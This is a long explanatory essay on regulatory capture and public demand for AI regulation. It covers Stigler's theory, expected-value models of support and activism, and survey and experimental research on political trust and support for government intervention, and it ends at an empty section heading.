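# Does Believing That Industry Will Capture Regulators Reduce Demand for AI Regulation?

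## What does it mean to think capture is inevitable, and how could that change demand?

Regulatory capture occurs when the lawmakers or officials who ought to keep an industry in check come to serve that industry instead. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting, and it has long been used outside universities. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators on the left and the right blamed captured agencies. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest case. A handful of companies hold much of the expertise and computing power, and they lobby hard. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of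 them.

People say they want AI regulated. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a UK survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with the technology. Many people also suspect that the companies will write or bend the rules. That suspicion might lead them to want less regulation, or to want just as much but do less to get it.

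The difference between stated support and active demand is easy to miss in a poll. Stated support is what people say they want in surveys, and active demand is what they do about it: voting on the issue, contacting officials, donating, organising, or speaking up at work. Most of the evidence on how the two differ concerns other industries (tobacco, banks, social media), so using these terms for AI assumes that they apply there too.

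### Capture, from Stigler onwards

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) and help in fixing prices. Cash attracts new firms that then share it, a problem that control over entry avoids. As an example of such control, Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that then licensed American airlines, which had not let in a new trunk carrier since 1938.

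Why would voters put up with this? Stigler took the quotas that limited oil imports, which by his figure cost Americans $5 billion a year or more, and remarked that a direct and informed vote would reject them. Voters never get that vote. Polling everyone on every such issue would cost far too much time, so voters hand wide discretion to representatives, and an oil refiner has much more reason than a motorist to watch what the representatives do with it. Nobody in this story has to take a bribe. Capture comes out of the ordinary workings of representative government, which is why people read Stigler as showing that nothing can stop it. (He did allow exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. And Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article.)

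*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later models of capture. The standard one has three tiers: a legislature, a regulator and a firm. The firm knows its costs but the legislature does not, so the legislature employs a regulator to learn them. Capture happens when the firm gives the regulator a payoff to keep quiet. Other models replace the payoff with a later job in the industry (the "revolving door"), selective information, threats, or influence over the members of a committee.

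Definitions of capture vary a lot. Dal Bó's broad definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process "through which special interests affect state intervention". Economists also use a narrow one, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that should control it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, because the industry intended this and acted on the intention. By this definition, an industry that merely benefits from a rule has not captured the regulator. Wei and colleagues also require an outcome against the public interest, and they stress that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful, since firms know things that regulators need to know.

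Under the broad definition, people who think capture is inevitable are nearly right, since some special interest influences almost every rule. But that influence doesn't show that a rule is useless. People can easily accept the broad claim and then draw conclusions that require a much stronger one.

Firms also try to influence people outside government. Birhane and colleagues separate the capture of regulators from the capture of knowledge, which includes paying for research, sponsoring academic conferences and supplying the people journalists quote. They cite an analysis of the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. Commercial capture is a convenient name for the whole situation, in which firms' interests steer the rules, agencies, research and debate that ought to check those firms. Regulatory capture is the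 part that concerns lawmakers and agencies. Birhane and colleagues sorted the methods into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but they say the count does not measure how far capture has gone.

### A matter of degree

Carpenter and Moss argue that capture should be judged by degree, not as a yes-or-no question. They call capture strong when it distorts a rule so much that the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, and weak when industry has made the rule worse but the public still benefits from it. Contributors to their edited volume closely studied a range of mostly American agencies and found that capture was far from complete in each.

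Some famous examples of capture look weaker on closer study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and scholars long saw this as a favour to existing stations, which wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that when Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record, they found essentially no evidence of improper pressure. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

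Part of the trouble is that Stigler proposed to infer a law's purpose from who gains by it. But every rule leaves somebody better off, so, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, a search for winners is practically certain to find some. Even Stigler's main example is open to another reading. He studied why American states set such different weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, and found stricter limits where railways ran short hauls and so had more to fear from trucks. That looks like capture by the railways. Yet for four-wheel trucks, the limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better, which was Stigler's stand-in for the public's interest in protecting its highways. On this reading, the limits reflected the interests of farmers and the public as well as the railways.

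If capture varies, something must be limiting it where it is weaker. Moss and Carpenter suggest judicial review, a press that reports on agencies, requirements that agencies publish draft rules and take comments, independent experts, and officials whose job is to argue against the agency's view. They conclude that capture is treatable, and that abolishing a rule makes sense only when capture is strong, which they suspect is rare.

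How far this applies to AI is less clear. Carpenter and Moss admit that they may miss some capture because they require evidence of intent. *Law Proofing the Future* lists features of the AI industry that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, firms that know far more than officials do, and concentrated resources. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. Two years later, Birhane and colleagues want policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. A person can agree with them without being a fatalist, because people can still respond to an emergency.

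### Fatalism, cynicism, distrust and efficacy

Capture fatalism is the belief that capture will happen whatever citizens or lawmakers do. Carpenter and Moss find fatalism of this kind on the left, on the right and in the centre, and they suspect that some of it is strategic. Someone who wants less regulation anyway has an obvious use for the view that regulation always fails. (This is a form of the futility argument, which holds that a reform will change nothing and is therefore not worth having. A forum post titled *reverse regulatory capture* describes industries that cry "capture" to fend off rules they dislike.)

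Cynicism is the belief that those in power act from self-interest. Cynics are often fatalists too, but they needn't be. For example, someone can believe that politicians care only about re-election and conclude that voters should threaten to vote them out more often.

Political distrust is low confidence that government will act competently and honestly. Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, argues that most scholars have theorised trust and neglected distrust. *Beyond Trust* also separates distrust, roughly a settled expectation of bad behaviour, from mistrust, a wary doubt. In its 13 surveys across 11 countries, trust was a minority position everywhere, and 20–40% of the public had no coherent attitude of trust. "Distrustful" therefore covers both people who have given up on the government and people who are watching it warily, and there is no reason to expect the two groups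 to behave alike.

Fatalists differ from cynics in their political efficacy, the belief that one can take part in politics (internal efficacy) and that government responds (external efficacy). Surveys measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements. In the questionnaire used for *Political grief and ambiguous loss in a threatened democracy*, respondents show internal efficacy by claiming to be better informed about politics than other people, and a lack of external efficacy by agreeing that "people like me" have no say in what the government does. Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991), in *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, tested four questions on internal efficacy and found that they measured a single thing, distinct from both external efficacy and trust. A third kind, collective efficacy, is the belief that people acting together can change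 an outcome. A capture fatalist has almost no external or collective efficacy when it comes to keeping an industry from steering its own rules, but may still feel able to get a pothole fixed.

Shingles (1987), in *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, draws on the sociologist William Gamson's idea that trust bears on whether people need to act, and efficacy on whether acting will work. Trusting citizens can stay at home because they expect decent decisions anyway, while cynics have to protect themselves. In Shingles's own model, people who distrust those in office need only confidence in their own abilities to be moderately active in ordinary politics, but a lot of activity requires some faith that elections and institutions work. The political scientist Ada Finifter had proposed a similar scheme in 1970, from which Bertrand Kobayashi took the hypotheses for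 a thesis. In Finifter's scheme, cynics who feel effective turn to reform, and those who feel powerless withdraw or look for a way out of the system altogether.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. The review *Social movements and collective behavior* defines political cynicism as the opposite of political efficacy, which excludes cynics who still feel able to influence politics. Shingles worried that the average citizen might not make such distinctions, in which case no questionnaire could measure them separately. So when a researcher reports that cynicism goes with lower participation, the meaning of the finding depends on whether the questions were about politicians' motives or the respondent's power.

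### When does belief in capture end support for a rule?

Suppose a pollster asks someone about a proposed rule. Let *c* be the chance, as that person sees it, that the industry will capture the rule. Let *B* be the value of a sound rule, *K* the value of a captured one, and *C* the cost of regulating at all (slower products, taxes to pay inspectors), with "no rule" counting as zero. The person supports the rule if

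(1 − *c*)*B* + *cK* > *C*.

Suppose *B* = 100, *C* = 10, and the person thinks a captured rule does some harm, so *K* = −20. If they put the chance of capture at one half, the rule is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to them, well above the cost. At *c* = 0.75, it is worth 25 − 15 = 10, which equals the cost, so support ends there. In general, the tipping point is (*B* − *C*)/(*B* − *K*).

Suppose the person thinks a captured rule would still do some good, so that *K* = +20. Even if they are certain of capture, they still support the rule, because it is worth 20 and costs 10.

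| Value of a captured rule (*K*) | Support ends when *c* reaches | Net value if capture is certain |
|---|---|---|
| −80 | 0.50 | −90 |
| −20 | 0.75 | −30 |
| 0 | 0.90 | −10 |
| +10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| +20 | never | +10 |

For a fatalist *c* is close to 1, the term in *B* all but vanishes, and what remains is whether *K* exceeds *C*. So fatalism ends support only in people who think a captured rule is little better than none, or worse. This is Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture, seen from the citizen's side. (Moss and Carpenter give a similar test in a footnote, with different letters: take the benefits of a rule, subtract its costs and the damage done by capture, and see whether the result still clears a threshold.)

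*K* depends on what people think a captured rule is like. If they have Stigler's kind in mind, in which big firms use licences to shut out small ones, *K* may well be negative. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Moss and Carpenter also think that pressure to loosen regulation ("corrosive capture") is now more common than the use of regulation to block competitors. A weak rule probably has a *K* of zero or slightly above. If capture means that no rule passes, there is no benefit and no cost. The expected value is then (1 − *c*)(*B* − *C*), which is positive whenever *c* is below 1, so a person who expects the bill to fail has no reason to oppose it.

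There is a catch, which a letter from 1892 illustrates. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who was soon to be US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that oversaw railways. The commission, he wrote, satisfied the popular clamour for supervision while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal. A person who sees AI regulation this way may think a toothless rule worse than none, because it uses up the political pressure that might have produced a real one. (Carpenter and Moss note that the letter proves only what Olney predicted. It does not show that the commission behaved that way.)

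Yes-or-no polls also miss how strongly people support a rule. With *K* = +20, someone who expects no capture values the rule at a net 90, and a fatalist values it at a net 10. Both would tell a pollster they support it, but only the first is likely to care much if the bill fails, or to rank AI above other issues at an election.

People don't do these calculations in their heads, and they back or oppose rules for reasons unrelated to expected value, such as which party proposed them. They can also doubt a rule without thinking about capture. Perceived effectiveness, the belief that a given rule would achieve its aim if adopted, may be low because officials seem incompetent or because the technology seems impossible to police. The model is useful because it predicts that the same belief in capture will affect people differently depending on *K*, a quantity pollsters rarely ask about.

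### Wanting a rule and working for it

Deciding whether to act involves a different calculation. A person acts if the gain from changing the outcome, multiplied by their perceived chance of changing it, exceeds the effort required.

The person with *K* = +20 is certain of capture and supports the rule anyway. Suppose a campaign group asks them to help stop the companies from rewriting it. Success would raise the rule's value from 20 to 100, a gain of 80, while the effort of joining counts as a loss of 2 on the same scale. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if they think it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. If they think it adds five points, the expected gain is 4 and they join. If they think it adds one point, the expected gain is 0.8 and they stay at home. A fatalist, who believes that capture will happen whatever anyone does, thinks joining adds about zero,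 so no gain, however large, would make it worthwhile. Such a person can still support the rule but will not act to protect it.

Expecting capture also shrinks the gain from campaigning. Suppose the campaign is only about getting the rule passed, and the fatalist rates its chances the same as everyone else does. If taking part raises the chance of passage by five percentage points, someone who expects a sound rule and stands to gain 90 from it can expect a gain of 4.5, which exceeds the effort of 2. The fatalist stands to gain only 10 from the rule, so the expected gain is 0.5, which is less than the effort. The fatalist would still vote yes in a referendum but wouldn't spend an evening campaigning.

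These chances are far too high for a single person. Almost nobody can shift a national law's chances by five points, and people who reasoned strictly this way would hardly ever vote. They seem to consider what a group can do instead. *Social movements and collective behavior* cites work by the psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues that identifies perceived efficacy as a main predictor of collective action. People join in when they believe that joining makes the goal more likely. *Social Capital, Political Efficacy and Chinese Residents’ Willingness to Participate* applies the same reasoning to food safety, on the premise that people try harder when they think trying is more likely to work. A fatalist doesn't believe that people acting together can change the outcome.

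### Anger and distrust of firms

So far, belief in capture can only leave demand where it was or push it down. Two forces can push it up.

Anger gives people a reason to act that does not depend on winning. Somebody who has just read that a company gutted a safety bill may write to their representative because doing nothing feels intolerable. In the model, this motive is a value attached to the act itself. If that value is 3 and the effort of writing is 2, they write the letter even if they think it has no chance of succeeding. But anger fades and a campaign for a law can take years, so the motive may not last.

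The less someone trusts AI companies to behave well unsupervised, the more a sound rule is worth to them. For example, a news story about lobbying might raise a reader's estimate of the chance of capture from 0.5 to 0.8. With *B* = 100, *K* = −20 and *C* = 10, and if nothing else changes, the value of the rule falls from 40 to 4, which is less than *C*, so the reader turns against it. But the same story may also persuade the reader that the companies are worse than they had thought. If that raises *B* to 200, the rule is worth 24 even at the higher chance of capture, and the reader still supports it.

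*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who trusted the government less were also less supportive of AI regulation, both softer and stronger, as were those who trusted AI companies more. (For stronger regulation, the link with trust in companies disappeared after accounting for how risky people thought AI was.) But in a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, distrust raises demand for regulation even where people think officials are corrupt. News of capture reflects badly on both officials and firms, so theory alone doesn't settle whether it will raise or lower demand for regulation.

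### How to tell the routes apart

A survey experiment is the cleanest way to measure the effect of believing that capture is inevitable. Researchers would show randomly chosen respondents different information and compare their answers. One group would read nothing, and a second would read that companies lobbied to weaken an AI bill. Comparing only these two groups wouldn't isolate the belief, because the story changes people's view of the companies as well as their view of whether anyone can stop them. A third group would therefore read the same story with an added claim that such lobbying nearly always succeeds, whatever lawmakers do, and a fourth would read it with an account of an agency that resisted industry pressure. The companies behave equally badly in both versions, so any difference between the third and fourth groups comes from the belief that capture is inevitable.

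If believing that capture is inevitable makes people want less regulation, the group that read of inevitable success should report less support. The drop should come mostly from respondents who say a captured rule would be useless or harmful, so the survey has to ask about this. If the belief only makes people less likely to act, support should be about the same in both groups, but fewer people in the group that read of inevitable success should take a real opportunity to act, such as messaging a legislator or donating part of their survey payment. Their sense of collective efficacy should also be lower. If anger at firms or distrust of them has a stronger effect, the groups that read about the lobbying should want more regulation than people who read nothing.

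The wording of a survey question could hide any effect of fatalism on support for regulation. Asked whether the government should require safety tests for AI, most people probably picture a requirement that works, which amounts to setting *c* at zero. A fatalist can sincerely support that requirement. To detect the effect, researchers would have to ask about the rule as respondents expect it to turn out.

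Polls without random assignment are harder to interpret. If people who expect capture also want less regulation, the belief may have changed their minds, or they may have already disliked regulation and adopted the belief as a respectable reason for their view. Historical cases pose a similar problem because a scandal that exposes a captured agency usually also exposes the harm the industry did, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two revelations on demand for regulation.

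## Do people who distrust government want less regulation?

Few surveys ask whether people expect an industry to capture its regulators, but many ask whether people trust the government. Researchers have argued for decades about what the answers mean for policy. If people who distrust the government want it to do less, then people who expect capture probably do too, since a captured agency is one kind of untrustworthy government. Many political scientists have held roughly this view of distrust. Some economists hold nearly the opposite, that distrustful people want more regulation, even from officials they know to be corrupt. Correlations in surveys support both views, but when experiments change people's trust, their support for government policies usually barely changes.

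### Distrust as a reason to say no

The political scientist Marc Hetherington argued in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that distrust of government had made American policy more conservative since the 1960s, to the point that neither Jimmy Carter nor Bill Clinton governed much like John F. Kennedy or Lyndon Johnson. The public did not grow more conservative over the same period. In his account, people lost trust in the government, and with it their willingness to back social programmes it would have to run.

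Devine (2024), in *Political trust and redistribution preferences*, describes trust as a shortcut people use to decide whether to support what the government proposes. The shortcut should matter most to people who have to give something up. For example, a rich person pays for a welfare programme without using it, and a conservative who backs one has to set aside a principle, so both need some confidence that the money will do what politicians promise. A poor person on the left needs less persuading. In some American research, trust in government had a larger effect on support for social spending among conservatives than among liberals, which fits this explanation. The issues people have in mind also seem to matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans' trust in government stopped predicting their views on race and redistribution and began to predict their views on foreign and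 defence policy.

The same reasoning applies to regulation. Someone who thinks officials are dishonest or incompetent will expect less from a rule those officials enforce, which lowers the rule's value in the support model.

### Why anyone would want rules from a corrupt government

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) tries to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. It models a society that has to decide whether to restrict who may start a business.

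People in the model are either civic or uncivic, depending on how their families raise them. Each person can do routine work, which produces 0, or become an entrepreneur and produce an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Civic entrepreneurs harm nobody. Uncivic ones pollute, cheat or sell shoddy goods, and each does damage *e* to society, where *e* is greater than 1, so the damage always exceeds what they produce.

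Everyone then votes on whether to regulate. Without regulation, everyone starts a business. If *u* is the uncivic share of the population, society ends up with

1/2 − *ue*,

which is average output minus the damage. (This leaves out a tiny productivity bonus for civic entrepreneurs, which matters only for breaking ties.)

With regulation, every entrepreneur needs permission from an official. The officials come from the same population, so they are just as likely to be uncivic as anyone else, and they can't tell a civic applicant from an uncivic one. Civic officials refuse everybody. Uncivic officials demand a bribe. Civic applicants won't pay it, and uncivic applicants pay if their business would earn more than the bribe costs. A bribe of *b* attracts a share 1 − *b* of the uncivic applicants, so an official who wants the most money maximises *b*(1 − *b*) and charges 1/2. A business opens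 only when an uncivic official meets an uncivic applicant from the more productive half, which happens with probability *u*²/2. Such a business produces 3/4 on average, so society ends up with

(*u*²/2)(3/4 − *e*).

Suppose each uncivic business does damage of 1.5. The two outcomes are then:

| Uncivic share of the population | Society's total with free entry | Society's total with regulation |
|---|---|---|
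| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.38 |

Regulation only gets in the way when everyone is civic, but when everyone is uncivic, society is much better off with it. Every official then takes bribes, but having to pay the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses from opening. With these numbers, voters choose to regulate once about 37% of people are uncivic. They would like even more control than they get, since a complete ban on private business would bring the total back up to zero. Everyone in this society knows that the officials are corrupt, but they think business is worse.

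The vote also affects how families raise their children. Civic people do slightly better without regulation, thanks to the small bonus, but uncivic people do better with it, because they can pay bribes when they apply and collect them when they are officials. So a society tends to settle into one of two self-sustaining states, which Aghion and colleagues call equilibria: high trust with little regulation, or low trust with heavy, corrupt regulation.

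In the support model, a corrupt rule in this society has a positive *K*, so people want it even when they are certain of corruption. But this result depends on corrupt officials still obstructing business. If they instead approved every applicant, regulation would leave the all-uncivic society at −1.00, the same as under free entry, and voters would have no reason to want it. That version is closer to corrosive capture, in which industry gets its rules loosened. The model explains why people might want rules from officials who extort businesses, but it is much less informative about officials who serve them.

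### What distrustful people say they want

Aghion and colleagues tested these ideas with the World Values Survey, an international survey. Their basic measure of distrust is the share of people who say that you can't be too careful in dealing with others. This measures distrust of strangers, whereas Hetherington studied distrust of government. Across 57 countries, distrust of strangers accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally (R² = 0.32), and about a tenth of the variation in how rigid employment law is. The link with business entry holds after adjusting for income, education and population, and also when the measure is distrust of civil servants or of companies. It doesn't hold among poor countries alone. Some of the exceptions are former communist countries with low trust and light regulation, which Aghion and colleagues say had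 not yet reached an equilibrium.

A country can have heavy regulation without public demand for it, so the study also covers what people said they wanted. About 92% of Russians and 82% of East Germans thought that the government should control wages by law, as did 78% of Spaniards and 60% of the French. In English-speaking and Nordic countries, fewer than half did. Distrust of strangers accounts for a third of the variation between countries in these answers too.

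The most useful results compare individuals within the same country. The table shows how much more strongly distrustful people held each view, after adjusting for age, gender, education and income. The first two views were measured on ten-point scales. The third, that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market one, comes from a 2006 survey of former communist countries.

| Whom the person distrusts | Thinks competition is harmful | Wants government to take more responsibility | Prefers a planned economy |
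|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | +0.10 | +0.16 | +4.0 percentage points |
| Civil servants (last column: the government) | +0.08 | +0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) | +3.2 percentage points |
| Major companies (last column: foreign companies) | +0.39 | +0.20 | +7.8 percentage points |

If anything, people who distrust officials want the state to do slightly more, but the differences are small. These questions are also only a rough guide to whether people think the government is corrupt, since someone can lack confidence in civil servants for being slow. In every column, distrust of companies goes with a bigger difference than distrust of officials.

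After communism collapsed, people in the former communist countries saw more corruption and wanted more state control, as the model predicts. In the 2006 survey, 81% of households there said that corruption had risen since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the belief that competition is harmful also grew by about half a point more there than in the rich countries of the OECD. But many people had also lost jobs and savings. Aghion and colleagues adjusted for unemployment, growth and inequality and found that these mattered much less, but the effect of corruption is hard to isolate in a decade when a whole economic system fell apart.

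### Confidence in the state, compared with confidence in firms

In *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, Pitlik and Kouba (2014) objected that Aghion and colleagues had tested their most striking claim only indirectly, and only in former communist countries. They argued that someone who distrusts strangers will probably distrust both officials and executives, and that what that person wants from the state should depend on which of the two they distrust more.

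The study used answers from more than 100,000 people in 37 countries, collected between 1990 and 2008. It measured support for government intervention on an index from 0 to 1, based on three questions about state ownership of business, government responsibility for people's welfare, and competition. Trust in strangers by itself had no detectable link with the index, but people with more confidence in the state relative to major companies tended to support more intervention. Having total confidence in the state and none in companies, rather than the reverse, was associated with a score about 0.14 higher.

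When Pitlik and Kouba entered the two kinds of confidence separately, people with less confidence in companies wanted more intervention. In standardised terms, this link was about six times as strong as the link with confidence in the state, which was barely detectable. The American survey on AI described earlier, by contrast, found links with both kinds of trust. The gap in confidence also mattered more on a question about state control of firms. That question is closer to regulation than anything in the main index, but only about a third of the sample answered it.

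These results partly reconcile the two camps. Among distrustful people, those who have more confidence in companies than in the state want less intervention than those who have more confidence in the state, so distrust doesn't always raise demand for regulation. But low confidence in the state makes little difference by itself, which is evidence against the idea that it turns people against regulation. If believing in capture makes someone think worse of both regulators and companies, the results suggest that their lower opinion of companies will affect their demand for regulation more.

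### Changing trust and watching what happens

All of this evidence is correlational. Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, points out that analyses of national surveys can show the effect of trust only under untestable assumptions. Peyton instead ran three randomised survey experiments on political corruption, which produced large increases in trust in government but had negligible effects on support for redistribution. These effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero and about the same size as those in two placebo experiments.

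Devine ran four experiments on nearly 7,000 people in the UK between 2020 and 2022. Some respondents read a short account by an anonymous scientist who had worked with the government and found it competent and honest. Others read the same account with the judgements reversed, and a placebo group read about working in a bookshop. Everyone then said how much they trusted the government and whether spending on pensions, the National Health Service and unemployment benefits should rise or fall.

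On average, the accounts changed trust by about a third of the difference between Labour and Conservative voters, but they hardly changed support for spending. The largest effects on support were at most a tenth of the difference between the two parties' voters, and none was statistically significant. Devine also tested two conditions under which the theory says trust should matter most, and neither made a difference. One version of the account mentioned that politicians handled public money well, and in two of the experiments half of the respondents heard that higher spending would mean higher taxes.

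A few minutes of reading may be too little to change views on welfare, so Devine also used a Swiss survey that questioned about 12,600 people repeatedly between 1999 and 2018. When a person's trust in the federal government rose or fell, their views on social spending and on taxing high incomes hardly changed, either that year or later. People who generally trusted the government more did favour slightly more social spending. The difference between the least and most trusting was about 0.1 on a three-point scale.

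An earlier set of experiments, by contrast, suggests that distrust may reduce support for government action. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2013) recruited about 10,000 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They began by showing people how unequal incomes in the United States had become. The share who called inequality a very serious problem rose by more than a third, but support for most policies that might reduce it barely changed, and trust in government fell. Kuziemko and colleagues suspected that the loss of trust held back support, because people reminded of a problem may blame the government for it and then doubt that the government can fix it.

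To find out, the researchers tried to lower trust in government without changing anything else. They asked a small group why they distrusted the government, and the usual answer was that politicians work for themselves and their richest donors. So they wrote questions that made new respondents think about lobbyists, the Wall Street bailout and campaign contributors, and showed them a ranking that placed the United States in the bottom quarter of OECD countries for government transparency. These prompts come very close to making people think about capture.

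Trust fell by 5.8 percentage points. Support also fell for aid to the poor, including food stamps and public housing, and people ranked private charity higher as a way to reduce inequality. Support for the minimum wage did not change. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute this to the minimum wage not requiring anyone to send money to Washington. The same team's other experiments moved support for the minimum wage more easily than support for most spending programmes, so the lack of change here probably doesn't just reflect fixed views. This result is the closest thing in this literature to a test of how distrust affects support for a rule on companies.

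The estate tax is a tax on what the very rich leave to their heirs. People whose trust the researchers had lowered were just as likely to say the tax should rise, but much less likely to say they would petition a senator to raise it. The drop in willingness to petition was more than half the size of the difference between liberals and conservatives. This is one result among many, and it only measures what people said they would do. But it is what we would expect if distrust weakens active demand without changing stated support.

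Kuziemko and colleagues found an effect where Peyton and Devine did not, and Devine thinks the most likely reason is the difference in treatments. Kuziemko and colleagues used a bundle of hostile questions and a transparency ranking, while the others used a short text. Devine also notes that the effect Kuziemko and colleagues found was fairly small and confined to transfers to the poor. Their bundle may change more than trust, since thinking about donors and bailouts could make people gloomy about politics in general, or about anything that costs money.

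The most recent and largest experiment covers a subject close to capture. Busso, Messina and Quigua (2026), in *Perceptions of Corruption and Preferences for Redistributive Policies*, surveyed 21,471 people in eight Latin American countries. One group read about public corruption, with the example of Odebrecht, a construction company that paid at least $788 million in bribes across the region. Another read about tax evasion by the rich, with the example of the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that helped clients hide money offshore. Both groups became more likely to say that firms and rich people influence policy to get favourable laws and tax exemptions.

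They did not turn against government action. Support rose slightly for taxing rich households more heavily than middle-class ones. Support for raising corporate taxes, value-added tax or income tax to pay for social spending didn't change in either direction, nor did support for larger pensions or cash transfers, and the sample was big enough to detect quite small shifts. The group that read about bribery was less satisfied with public services but more inclined to agree that the state has the means to reduce inequality. So these readers came to see more elite influence over the laws without becoming fatalists about the state. (The respondents were younger and better educated than the population, as online samples tend to be.)

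### Why surveys and experiments disagree

The simplest explanation is that something else produces both trust and policy views. Devine suggests political morality, ideology or personality, all of which change slowly. For example, someone whose family was helped by the welfare state when they were growing up might trust the government and favour social spending for life. In a survey, the two attitudes would go together. But if a scandal lowered that person's trust for a year, there would be no reason for their view of social spending to change. The Swiss data fit this explanation, since trusting and distrustful people hold different policy views, but a given person's views don't change when their trust rises or falls.

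Regulation may also cause distrust. Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues, in *Externalities and Distrust*, propose that this happens because people disagree about how serious a problem is, and those who worry most about it blame the government for rules they consider too lenient. These people would tell a pollster that they distrust the government and want stricter rules, but they would distrust it because they think the rules are too weak.

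Cline, Williamson and Xiong (2022), in *Trust, regulation, and market efficiency*, start from the theory that interest groups obtain regulation for their own benefit. They argue that this is more worthwhile where trust is low, because honest business with strangers is harder and politicians are less accountable. Low-trust countries might then have many rules on opening a business because existing firms wanted them, as Stigler would have expected, whatever the public thought. Aghion and colleagues attribute a third of the variation between countries to distrust, but some of that could be due to capture.

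The experiments also have weaknesses. Reading a 150-word account can change what people say about trust a minute later without changing what they expect from the government, and it can't reproduce the effect of thirty years of scandals. The Swiss panel covers a long period, but Switzerland is rich and the typical person's trust moved by only about one point on a ten-point scale, so the panel can't show what a collapse in trust would do. An average effect of zero can also hide differences between people, and the support model predicts that the effect will depend on *K*. Devine found little difference in reactions by age, education, party or ideology, but nobody asked the respondents what a badly run programme would be worth to them.

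Still, the null results are hard to dismiss. They come from the United States, the UK and Switzerland, and from two quite different methods. If distrust of government had a strong general effect on what people want from it, at least one of these studies should have detected it. The effect that Kuziemko and colleagues found is probably real, but too narrow to support Hetherington's argument.

### From welfare to the regulation of one industry

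None of these experiments asked about regulating an industry. They mostly measured support for spending, and the difference between spending and regulation may explain much of the disagreement. Charron, Harring and Lapuente (2019), in *Trust, Regulation and Redistribution*, argue that people with low trust want more regulation and less redistribution, and that both effects depend on the quality of a country's institutions. Redistribution requires people to hand money to a government they distrust, which passes it on to strangers they also distrust, while regulation restricts what those strangers can do. Hetherington's evidence concerns spending, racial policy and health care reform, while Aghion and colleagues looked mainly at rules and state control, so both could be right about their own subject.

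If so, the experiments tested distrust where it should reduce support the most, and found little effect. It would be surprising if distrust reduced support much more for a safety rule, which costs taxpayers almost nothing. The minimum wage result is consistent with this.

However, general questions about trust in government don't reliably identify people who expect capture. Someone can trust the government to pay pensions on time and still be sure that it will give in to the companies it regulates. A pension agency deals with millions of individuals, none of whom can sway its decisions, while an industry regulator deals every week with a few well-funded companies that know more than it does. General questions also group together people who think officials are corrupt, people who think officials are incompetent and people who merely dislike whoever won the last election, though only some of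 them expect capture.

The questions on state ownership and planned economies are a poor measure of support for regulation, because nationalising a company removes the owners who would do the lobbying, whereas regulation leaves them in place. A person who distrusts companies and is certain that they will capture any regulator might reasonably support nationalisation but see no point in regulation, and would still count as a supporter of intervention in Pitlik and Kouba's index. Rules on opening a business are also a poor stand-in for regulation of a powerful industry, since they apply to newcomers and most proposals to regulate such an industry are aimed at existing firms.

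Finally, people's views on welfare and taxes, which they have argued about all their lives, are hard to shift, but their views on a new industry may be easier to change. Kuziemko and colleagues could easily change support for only one policy, the estate tax, about which people were badly misinformed. Only 12% of those who had not seen the facts picked the right answer when asked what share of people who die leave estates that pay it. Telling people that only about one estate in a thousand pays the tax more than doubled support for raising it. When people know little about how a rule would work, a confident claim that the industry will capture it might have a similarly large effect on their support, whether or not the claim is true.

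## Do people stop supporting rules they expect to fail?

A person can trust officials and still expect a rule to fail because the problem is too big or the companies are too powerful. Psychologists have studied something close to this attitude by telling people that an event is certain, or only likely, and asking how they feel about it. Climate policy researchers have measured the attitude itself among ordinary citizens. Their results suggest that a rule may lose some support when people expect it to achieve little, and that it loses more when they expect it to hurt the wrong people.

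### Getting used to what is coming

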